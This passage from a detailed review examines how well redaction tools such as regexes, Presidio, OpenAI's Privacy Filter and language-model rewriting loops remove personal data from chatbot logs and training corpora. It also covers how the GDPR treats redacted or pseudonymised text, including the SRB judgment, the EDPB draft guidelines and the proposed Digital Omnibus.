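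The audit excluded Azure's categories for passport and national identity numbers because they produced many false alarms, although one flagged string was a real passport number. It therefore undercounts these numbers, as well as any personal data that both Azure and the original redaction missed.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report a much better result for Presidio in *ShareChat*. They collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude and three other services had made public through share links. After Presidio redacted the text, they used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to look for remaining personal data, and it flagged about 5% of the 1.3 million messages. They read 50 flagged entries and found that only 3.7% of the flags were correct. At that rate, about 2,350 of the flagged messages, or 0.2% of all messages, contained real personal data.

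Much of the gap between 70% and 0.2% comes from how the two teams counted. The 70% figure covers whole conversations and includes names that may be fictional, while the 0.2% figure covers single messages and is adjusted for false alarms.

Yan and colleagues conclude that their redaction is "highly effective", but they read only the entries that GPT-OSS flagged. Their 3.7% is the share of those flags that were correct, so it does not measure how much personal data Presidio missed. If 0.2% of the 1.24 million unflagged messages contained personal data, those messages would outnumber the real cases that GPT-OSS flagged. Ruling out a rate that low would take a random sample of about 1,500 unflagged messages. The team did remove over 100,000 messages before release because of their language or suspected personal data, so many of the flagged ones are probably gone.

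### Types that nobody set the tool to catch

Most of the strings in WildChat that Azure labelled as international bank account numbers were access tokens, which are codes that let a program use a service such as Telegram. None were bank account numbers. Anyone who copies a working token may be able to use the service as its owner. Zhao and colleagues do not name tokens among the types of data they removed. The audit found these tokens only because Azure mislabelled them, so WildChat may well contain more.

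Redacting the text also leaves the data published alongside it in place. Each WildChat conversation comes with the user's country, state and browser details, and a hash of the IP address. A computer can hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches, so a hash hides such an address only if it includes a secret value.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the hashes and browser details to link one user's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links conversations in a later release of WildChat by hash, country and state, but treats the results for individual users with caution. Facts from separate conversations, once linked, can together single someone out.

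DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset for training image models, has a much larger gap in coverage. It lists 12.8 billion web images with their captions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes two privacy measures: software that blurs faces by default, and a way for people to have their data removed. Neither removes names or numbers from the captions or text inside the images.

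Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset and used software to read the text in the images. They searched this text and the captions with Presidio and keywords, then checked flagged items by hand. They found payment cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. They also found 168 résumés that matched a public profile, such as a LinkedIn page, on at least three details. That implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the full dataset. The total is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some résumés and the count leaves out people without a public profile.

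Some of the personal data is in the information that cameras embed in photos, which the download tool saves along with the picture and caption. Hong and colleagues re-examined about 5,000 images with location tags and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of those also had a full name attached.

The face blurring, by contrast, missed faces it was meant to catch. In a sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's face detector flagged 1,445 in which the dataset's own software had found no face. A manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them, which implies 100 to 119 million such images in the full dataset. Most of these faces are tiny, so many of the people would be hard to recognise. The estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed.

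### Disclosures with no identifier

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, used a language model to search the opening exchanges of 40,000 conversations for those in which users revealed something about themselves. Half the conversations came from WildChat and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot logs. After checking the results by hand, the team kept 166 conversations. Nvidia's GLiNER model detected no PII in some of them.

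That is 0.4% of the conversations, but the true share is higher because the team excluded sexual content and languages other than English, and did not search later messages. The model used to detect disclosures also had an F1 of only about 0.73 on invented test texts.

*Trust No Bot* used a broader definition. GPT-4 labelled almost 15% of the conversations as touching on a sensitive subject outside the usual PII categories, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia. The question does not identify the user, but it could embarrass them if another detail or a linked conversation reveals who they are.

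Other disclosures are identifying in themselves. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that the research team considered releasing its participants' conversations but found them very hard to anonymise. Addresses were easy to replace with placeholders. A harder case was the team's example of someone who became an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a leadership role at a company in early 2023. Placeholders hide the course topic and the company, but a search based on the career details could still identify the person, as searches based on project descriptions did in the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts.

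A long history can also reveal facts that the user never states. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used a language model, Llama 3.3, to infer each person's country (F1 0.86), gender (0.76) and age bracket (0.51).

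The country score may be weak evidence about redacted text. According to the paper's introduction, the team removed named entities, but the methods section describes using the name tagger only to measure disclosure. Place names such as Lagos may therefore have stayed in the text, and messages in Portuguese would have pointed to Brazil anyway. The model also relied on stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its guesses are therefore more likely to expose people who fit the stereotypes, while others risk having false details attached to them.

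### How many hits in web text are real?

Developers who filter the web text used to train language models mostly rely on plain regexes, because the detection tool Presidio is too slow for that much text. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) tested how often the text these tools flag is actually personal data. They ran regexes and Presidio over two large training collections, C4 and the Pile. They then checked 200 matches of each type from each tool in C4 themselves, to avoid exposing the data to more people.

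| Type | Precision, regexes | Precision, Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 74.5% | 99% |
| Phone number | 67.5% | 95.5% |
| International bank account number | 7.5% | 98.5% |
| IP address | 38.5% | 26% |
| Payment card | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| US Social Security number | 0% | 0% |
| Name | Not tested | 52% |

The bank account result shows how useful a strong checksum is. The regexes flagged 53,806 strings and Presidio, which uses a checksum, flagged 4,777, but their precision rates imply that each found between 4,000 and 5,000 real account numbers. The checksum removed nearly 50,000 false alarms and few, if any, real account numbers. Presidio did poorly on IP addresses because it often labelled a single colon as one.

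Presidio flagged 2.35 million Social Security numbers in C4, and none of the 200 that the team checked was real. Given that sample, up to 1.5% of the hits, or about 35,000, could still be real. The team did come across some real numbers in C4, on a page listing them with the names of the dead Americans they belonged to. Raw hit counts are therefore a poor measure of how much personal data a collection contains.

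The team also read the 100 documents with the most hits. Of these, 31 were lists of phone numbers with their owners' names, and 8 were lists of US voters with their addresses. A filter that failed on one such page could expose hundreds of people.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) uses regexes to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which it describes as a small proportion of the potential personal information. The regexes cannot detect a US phone number that starts with the country code +1, and almost none of the phone numbers they flagged in the Pile were real. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) improved on these regexes.

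The new rules reject a phone number if another digit follows it, if its area code is invalid, or if a word such as "isbn" or "patent" appears in the 20 characters before it. They also reject some well-known numbers, such as 2147483647, which starts with a Dallas area code but is the largest integer many programs can store. The team ran the rules over the Pile and estimated precision by checking 250 hits of each type.

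| Type | Hits in the Pile | Estimated real | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP address | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| Phone number | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| Phone number with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Even with the new rules, nearly four in five of the ordinary phone number hits in the Pile are false. The simpler regexes of 2023 did much better on phone numbers in C4, probably because the Pile includes patents, scientific papers and technical discussions, which contain many other ten-digit numbers. Precision measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

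Neither study measured recall, so the number of real identifiers the rules missed is unknown. The older patterns were used in cleaning Dolma, the training data for the open model OLMo. If they worked as badly there as on the Pile, most of the strings they removed as phone numbers were harmless, while real phone numbers starting with +1 stayed in.

### Models that repeat personal data

A language model can reproduce personal data from its training text. Subramani and colleagues measured how often this happens in six Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, using the 483 hits from that dataset that they had confirmed as real personal data. For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and generated the most likely token at each step. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced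 2.7%.

The largest model repeated 19.6% of the email addresses and 14.2% of the IP addresses, but few phone numbers. The published percentages imply that it repeated two of 61 ordinary phone numbers and four of 81 with the country code, so the rates for phone numbers are very uncertain.

An exact match does not prove that the model memorised the item. If the text before an email address gives the person's name and employer, the model may be able to guess the address, which exposes it just as memorisation would. The test also gave the model the original text before each item, which an outsider may not have. With only ten tokens of that text, the model's answers were still partly right, with an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 is an exact match.

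Filtering out some personal data may also affect how a model handles the rest, but the evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may memorise leftover personal data after developers remove other items. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2025 study as evidence that better filtering also helps protect the items it misses.

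## Do redactors built on language models do better, and at what cost?

Large language models recognise more kinds of personal data than patterns do, and they led REDACT's ranking in all 25 languages. But they take seconds where a regex takes a fraction of a millisecond. The most capable ones also usually run on an outside company's servers, which then receive the unredacted text. For emails and numbers in standard formats, language models may do little better than a regex.

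### The case for patterns

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup compared four redactor designs in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), using 100 synthetic résumés averaging 523 characters. Each résumé had nine personal details to remove and six business terms to keep, such as skills and the employer's name. All four designs removed the applicant's name with a simple search, because the system already had the name.

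The first design added only regexes, and the second used Presidio. The third, a hybrid, used Presidio for names and regexes for nearly everything else. The "fast hybrid" ran spaCy's name tagger without Presidio.

| Design | Personal data removed | Business terms kept | Load time | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 100% | 0.8 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 5,021 ms | 37.6 ms |
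| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 1,417 ms | 30.2 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 100% | 1,699 ms | 13.5 ms |

The regexes removed all 600 phone numbers, email addresses, street addresses, ZIP codes and birth dates. They missed the 100 names that applicants gave as references, because those names were neither known in advance nor in a fixed format. Without the search for the applicant's own name, the regexes would have removed only 67% of the personal data.

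The perfect scores depended on adjustments for these résumés. The team added patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and birth dates to Presidio. The name tagger tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so the team wrote a list of words for it to ignore. They also set Presidio to detect only six types of data, which did not include places or dates. With its default settings, Presidio would probably have removed "Memphis", which the test counted as a term to keep. The résumés contained only five different reference names, so the test provides little evidence about unusual ones. Yashwant and colleagues expect some misses on real text.

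Speed is a weak reason to leave out the name tagger when a language model will read the text anyway. The median call to the language model took 9.1 seconds, and even Presidio added only 0.4% to that. The difference matters more in bulk work. At these rates, one processor core would take about three minutes to process a million résumés with regexes, just under four hours with the fast hybrid and more than ten hours with Presidio.

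Regexes are also predictable and easy to check. Yashwant and colleagues recommend falling back on the regexes if the name tagger fails to load, since leaking some names is better than leaking everything.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, takes context into account without the computation needed to generate text. It is a tagger with 1.5 billion parameters, only 50 million of which are active for any one token, so it can run on a laptop. It tags eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

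The model assigns every token a probability for each of 33 labels. Each category of personal data has four labels, for the beginning, middle or end of an item and for an item that is a single token. The remaining label marks tokens that aren't personal data. Software then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so the end of a phone number, for example, can't appear without a beginning. Users can adjust this step to redact more or less text.

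OpenAI also highlights that the model adapts quickly. Further training on SPY, the set of medical and legal questions, raised its F1 from 54% to 96%, and de Bourcy and colleagues report that 1% of the training data was enough to reach 88%. With 10% of the data, precision rose from 41% to 96% and recall from 80% to 96%, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the model may miss initials and unfamiliar kinds of password, as well as rare names, and may remove the names of public organisations. It also has trouble with information split between two places in a text. In one test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then much later writes "'marigold' is 7281-0543-98217". Recall fell as the distance between the two statements grew.

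The team suspects that the training data had too few such examples, but the model's design also limits how much context it can use. Each of its eight layers draws on 128 tokens in either direction, so information can travel at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages. The model accepts documents of up to 128,000 tokens, but it can't use a clue on the first page to interpret a number on the tenth.

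The model can also remove too much. In OpenAI's own example, a project email, it masks the date of a product launch and the number of a project file, neither of which obviously identifies a private person. When de Bourcy and colleagues split personal details across lines, precision was only 45%, partly because the model labeled fragments of web addresses as names.

### Large language models as redactors

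In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) compared several language models with a conventional tagger based on BERT, a much smaller model. They trained most of the models on English text from AI4Privacy, but gave GPT-4 similar examples in its prompt instead. They tested the models on more text of the same kind, on Spanish and Italian, and on a different English dataset. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

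| Model | Same kind of text | Spanish | Italian | Different English dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 91%, 98% | 41%, 89% | 30%, 92% | 66%, 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98%, 96% | 98%, 88% | 96%, 97% | 83%, 70% |
| "DeepSeek-Q1" | 96%, 98% | 93%, 94% | 100%, 99% | 87%, 69% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 89%, 90% | 86%, 94% | 87%, 92% | 91%, 78% |

The language models' main advantage was precision. In Spanish, the BERT tagger found about as much personal data as Llama, but more than half of what the tagger flagged was harmless. Garza and colleagues' conclusion that language models generalise well holds for the two new languages but not for the different English dataset. On that dataset, every model missed more than a fifth of the personal data, and the two trained language models missed more than the tagger.

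A language model that rewrites the whole sentence can make errors that a tagger cannot. One model in the study turned "Thank you for your interest." into "Thank you for your interest, `<NAME>`!", although the original contained no name. Without training or examples, the models often failed to return a redacted sentence.

Generating text is also slow. Garza and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds per 150 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.9 seconds for GPT-4. A résumé like those in the ManpowerGroup test is about that long, so GPT-4 would take about 90 days to redact a million of them one at a time. Newer models may be faster, and a company could send many requests at once, but it would still pay for every token.

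Small language models may not be worth using for redaction. On RedactionBench, Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that small language models fine-tuned for the task did worse than BERT-based and GLiNER taggers, which were even smaller.

The Malaysian version of RAT-Bench shows most clearly how much text each tool damages. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* reports BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the redacted text shares with the original. An unchanged text scores 1, and even a perfect redactor would score slightly less because it has to remove the personal data. The rates below are averages over plain and non-standard wording.

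| Redactor | Re-identified, Malaysian English | BLEU | Re-identified, Bahasa Malaysia | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Presidio | 45% | 0.82 | 40% | 0.17 |
| Privacy Filter | 39% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's prompt | 23% | 0.94 | 29% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, longer list of types | 26% | 0.83 | 23% | 0.77 |

Presidio destroyed most of the text in Bahasa Malaysia and still left 40% of people identifiable. The team ran every tool as supplied, so an English name tagger was probably labelling ordinary Malay words as names. Claude Haiku with Anthropic's prompt preserved as much of the English text as Privacy Filter did and protected far more people. The gap appeared with non-standard wording, where re-identification rose from 18% to 59% after Privacy Filter but only from 21% to 24% after Claude Haiku.

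### Attacker-guided rewriting

A single instruction to redact leaves the model to decide what might identify someone. In 2025, Staab's team turned the inference attack described earlier into a defence. The method works in a loop:

1. The user lists the attributes to hide, such as occupation and place of residence.
2. A model acting as the attacker reads the text, guesses each attribute and explains which words gave it away. From Dana Whitlock's message, it would guess "ferry captain" and point to "the captain of the ferry that ran aground".
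3. A model acting as the editor rewrites those words, perhaps as "I was involved in an accident last year".
4. The attacker tries again on the new version. The loop stops when it can no longer infer anything on the list, or after a set number of rounds.

Krčo and colleagues tested this on RAT-Bench, using GPT-4.1 in both roles and varying only the list. The table shows the share of people re-identified afterwards. The last two rows come from their main test and are included for comparison.

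| Attributes on the list | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 that the benchmark uses | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| The types that Presidio covers | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| Presidio itself, no rewriting | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |

The loop protected people better than any other tool in the benchmark when it was given the right list of data types, but with Presidio's list it did no better than Presidio itself on explicitly stated facts, and it cost far more. Presidio's list leaves out occupation, education and marital status, so the attacker model wasn't told to guess them and nothing prompted the editor to change them.

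The 2% is therefore a best case. A benchmark's designers know which 15 attributes they will score, but a company redacting its customers' messages doesn't know which details a stranger could use. Adding ten unnecessary attributes did little harm, which suggests that a company should err on the side of a longer list. The list alone accounts for much of the reduction in re-identification, since adding it to GPT-4.1's ordinary prompt cut the rate on plain text to 14%.

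### Defending against an attacker with web search

No fixed list can cover every detail that a search engine might match. Li and colleagues therefore designed AURA, which builds a list for each text. It starts with eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, and prompts a model with web search to find what else in the transcript could identify the speaker. It then uses Staab's loop only to identify the passages that the loop changes. AURA blanks out those passages in the original and writes several sets of replacements. One model checks how much an attacker could still infer from each version, and another checks how much useful content is lost. AURA picks the safest version, using usefulness to break ties.

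The team tested it on the 53 Anthropic Interviewer transcripts described earlier, with three search-enabled attackers. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each interviewee, such as a job, with things that person had said, such as an opinion about AI. They then checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. A researcher comparing the views of nurses and teachers would need both the job and the opinion.

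| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Staab's loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list built for each text | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

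All versions of the loop and of AURA in this table used GPT-4.1. Building a separate list for each text at least halved the number of people each attacker identified and barely reduced usefulness. As on RAT-Bench, the choice of what to hide mattered more than the rewriting technique. Replacing only the risky passages preserved more than Staab's loop, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

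AURA still loses more than a quarter of the pairs, a considerable loss for a dataset meant for research. It also doesn't guarantee anonymity. Even no identifications in 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and a stronger attacker may identify more people. Li and colleagues also tried a method that swaps words at random to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal. At its strictest setting, nobody was identifiable, but none of the pairs survived.

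### Replacing real values with invented ones

A redactor can also replace each real value with an invented one of the same type, often called a surrogate, so "Dana Whitlock" might become "Ashley Wise" instead of `<PERSON>`. The text stays readable, and if the tool misses a name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. In the AgentDoxx tests, replacing true details with false ones protected people better than Presidio or paraphrasing did.

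*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a tool that does this on the user's device before a message goes to a chatbot. It finds personal data with regexes and two name taggers, stores the real values in an encrypted file and puts them back into the chatbot's answer. The average delay is 26 milliseconds. On about 1,100 synthetic messages, the altered text scored 94.9% for similarity in meaning to the original, compared with 81.6% when Presidio inserted placeholders. Jathanna compared only the messages and did not measure whether the chatbot's answers were better.

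The privacy results are less convincing. When Jathanna asked a language model to recover 196 original values, it recovered none from the text with surrogates and three from the text with placeholders, a difference that could be chance. The paper also reports that no personal data reached the chatbot in any message, but it counts a leak only if an entire value appears unchanged, so it would miss a case where the tool replaced a surname and left the first name.

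The tool deliberately leaves some real information in the message. If a user asks for pharmacies near a street address, it changes the house number by 2 to 8 but keeps the street, because otherwise the answer would be useless.

A chat application usually resends the earlier messages with each new one, so a tool that redacts only the latest message would keep sending the names from earlier turns. Jathanna's tool avoids this by keeping two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the chatbot.

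Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll (2026), in *Veil-Then-Reveal*, use a form of encryption that turns a phone or card number into another with the same layout. They report that their tool detected 97.9% of 11,322 personal details and protected 95.2% of those it detected. About 6.8%, or roughly 770 details, therefore stayed exposed. The paper attributes this exposure to detection failures, but by its own figures the tool missed only about 240 details and failed to protect about 530 that it had detected. One known gap is that the tool leaves incomplete dates, such as "20th September", unchanged.

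Dates are difficult for any tool of this kind, because random replacements can put a patient's discharge before the admission. Elmahallawy and colleagues offer the option of moving every date in a document by the same number of days, which preserves the order and the intervals. But anyone who knows one of the real dates, such as the date of a well-known accident mentioned in a message, can work out all the others.

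Surrogates replace only the details that the tool recognises. Elmahallawy and colleagues state that their method does not prevent inference from context, so Dana Whitlock's message would reach the chatbot with a false name but would still mention the ferry accident.

### Keeping the raw text away from outside providers

A company that uses the strongest rewriting methods with a hosted model must send the model's provider the personal data it wants removed. Running the model on the company's own computers avoids this, but Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Twice before You Leap* that small models damage the text badly when they run Staab's loop. The small attacker model identifies clues that aren't there, and the editor changes the text to remove them.

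Their solution adds a checker as a third role, which rates each of the attacker's guesses and discards those without real support in the text. If none remain, the loop stops. The table shows results on 525 synthetic Reddit conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, attacked the final text and rated how much of the meaning survived.

| Method | Model | Attributes inferred | Meaning kept, out of 10 |
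|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 10.0 |
| Loop | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 21% | 5.4 |
| Loop | Llama 3 8B, local | 19% | 3.5 |
| Loop with checker | Llama 3 8B, local | 21% | 7.1 |
| Loop with checker | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 21% | 7.8 |

The checker doubled the small model's score for meaning and reduced privacy by less than two percentage points. It helped the large model too, so the loop's tendency to overedit isn't limited to weak models. Five people who each compared 50 pairs of texts agreed with the ratings, preferring the version with the checker 88% of the time. The small model needs only about 4 GB of graphics memory, which many ordinary computers have, but the extra checks make each round slower.

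*Redact or Keep?* (2026) divides the work similarly for transcripts of school tutoring, also without sending them elsewhere. The first stage flags every possible name, and a second model removes those of real students but keeps names that belong to the lesson, such as those of people in a maths problem.

Protecting against web search is harder to do in-house. AURA worked about as well with Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. But Li and colleagues ran Qwen on an outside service, and the step that built each list used another hosted model with web search. Even if a company ran both models itself, the search queries could reveal the details it was trying to hide.

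## Does redacted text stop being personal data under the GDPR?

The GDPR applies to redacted text only if the text is still personal data rather than anonymous. That depends on who could still identify someone from the text, and how easily. If it is personal data, a company needs a legal basis for keeping or sharing it, and may have to include it when customers ask for a copy of their data.

### The wording of the law

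Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition covers people who can be identified indirectly, so it includes quasi-identifiers and contextual identifiers.

Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. A company that replaces customers' names with codes and stores the list of codes separately and securely has usually pseudonymised its data. Dana Whitlock's redacted message may not even meet this definition, because a stranger could work out who wrote it from a news report about the ferry.

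The GDPR's test for anonymity is in Recital 26, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the articles. The test covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by another person. That likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology.

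The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. For example, on a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits.

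### Singling out, linking and inferring

In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, published an opinion that described three risks in supposedly anonymous data. All three can arise in redacted text:

- Singling out means isolating one person's record. The phrase "the captain of the ferry that ran aground" does this.
- Linking means connecting records about the same person. If a redactor replaces a name with the same hash every time, anyone can collect all of that customer's messages.
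- Inferring means deducing something about a person from other details, such as a birth date from a remark about turning forty on a particular day.

The EDPB's draft turns these into three criteria: no record isolation, no linkage and no inference. Data that meets all three is anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may still be anonymous. A detailed free-text support ticket will often contain a combination of facts that appears in no other ticket, and the company then has to ask whether anyone could use that combination to distinguish the customer.

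The draft also limits which inferences can make information personal data. Someone might guess from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the guess does not make the sentence personal data about Connor. By contrast, a phone's location over 24 hours can reveal where its owner lives and works, even after a company has removed all direct identifiers.

### Whose means count?

For years, lawyers and regulators disagreed about whose ability to identify people matters. On the stricter view, data is personal for everyone if anyone can identify the person. The 2014 opinion came close to this view, treating a masked version as personal data if the controller kept the original records. A company that kept its original support tickets could therefore never give a supplier anonymous copies. On the relative view, the same copy can be personal data for the company and anonymous for the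 supplier.

In *Breyer* (2016), Patrick Breyer objected to German federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The government did not know who was using an address, but the internet provider did. The Court of Justice of the EU held that one person does not have to hold all the information needed to identify someone, but that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Because German law gave website operators a way to have the user identified after a cyberattack, the addresses could be personal data for the government.

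*OC v Commission* (2024) is closer to text redaction. The EU's anti-fraud office issued a press release about a Greek scientist without naming her, but gave her sex, her nationality, her father's occupation and details of her grant. The Court held that the release contained personal data. The EDPB points out that the release's intended readers included investigative journalists, who have better research skills than the average person.

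The most important case for redaction is *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte.

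A press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), summarises three findings from September 2025:

1. A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, because it is an expression of that person's thinking. The EDPS did not have to analyse the comments' content, purpose or effect to establish this.
2. Pseudonymised data is not personal data in all cases and for every person. Pseudonymisation may prevent anyone but the controller from identifying the people concerned.
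3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the controller could identify when it collected the data. Deloitte's position was irrelevant to that duty.

Under the first finding, a customer's complaint normally relates to the customer even when it is mostly about a late ferry. Under the third, a company must tell customers about a supplier that will receive their tickets, even if the supplier cannot identify anyone after redaction. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Deloitte could have identified the authors.

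The judgment concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the Court called that law's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's. The findings therefore apply to companies too.

### The regulators' guidance

The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the *SRB* judgment. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) explains in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* that the EDPB originally planned to cover anonymisation in the same document. The draft treated pseudonymised data as personal even when someone else held the additional information, which cannot be a general rule after *SRB*.

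The EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation take the relative view, according to the law firm Sidley in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace the 2014 opinion. The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

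The EDPB sets two limits on the relative view that matter for suppliers. One is that if data is personal for a controller, it is also personal for any processor (an organisation that handles data on the controller's behalf), even if the processor cannot identify anyone. Otherwise, a controller could escape the GDPR by outsourcing its work.

The other limit applies when a supplier is reasonably likely to pass the text to someone who may be able to identify the people in it. The text is then personal data for that transfer and for the new recipient, and indirectly for the supplier too. The EDPB bases this on *SRB* and on an earlier judgment about vehicle data held by the truck maker Scania.

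The draft gives little weight to some common arguments that redacted text is no longer personal data. A supplier cannot rely on its own lack of skill if it could easily hire someone to re-identify the data. A contract that bans re-identification is not equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's "lack of motivation", which is hard to prove and may change. But it accepts that the costs and risks of re-identification may outweigh what the recipient would gain.

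### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus, that would add three sentences to Article 4(1), as Millendorf describes in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. In substance, they state that:

- information is not personal data for everyone merely because one organisation can identify the person;
- it is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person;
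- it does not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

The first two sentences are close to *SRB*, but the third would narrow the current law. Suppose a supplier expects to send redacted tickets to a company with a matching customer list. Under the EDPB's reading, the tickets are personal data for the supplier. Under the Commission's wording, the company's list alone would not make them so.

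The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have rejected the change. In April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the existing definition and instead proposed a new Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying someone. The Council's final negotiating position, agreed on 21 October, also keeps the definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the EDPS had opposed the Commission's version, and the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

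The definition has therefore not changed. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. On 19 November 2026, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies urged lawmakers not to weaken data protection, in a statement published by the French human rights league in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

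The Commission also proposed amending the AI Act on the same day, and press reports sometimes call both proposals "the Digital Omnibus". Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act amendment in May 2026, while the GDPR changes remained before the Council, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The AI Act amendment is already in force, but it does not change what counts as personal data.

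### One support ticket in three hands

Suppose the ferry company treats Dana Whitlock's message as a support ticket, redacts it with Presidio and keeps the original. It does the same with a more ordinary message, which becomes "My name is `<PERSON>`. The evening ferry was late again and I would like a refund." The table applies the EDPB's draft to both.

| Who holds the redacted text | Captain's ticket | Refund ticket |
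|---|---|---|
| The ferry company | Personal data | Personal data |
| A supplier acting on the company's behalf | Personal data | Personal data |
| A supplier using the text for its own purposes | Personal data | Probably anonymous |
| The public | Personal data | Probably anonymous |

The company can identify both customers by searching its mailbox for the same sentences. Deleting the original refund request, along with any copies and logs, could make the redacted version anonymous. That would not be enough for the captain's message, because the company's staff know who commanded the ferry.

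If a language model provider only drafts replies for the company, it is normally a processor. Both tickets are then personal data when the provider handles them, even though it has never seen a name. The company still needs a data processing contract with the provider, and the provider has its own legal duties, including security.

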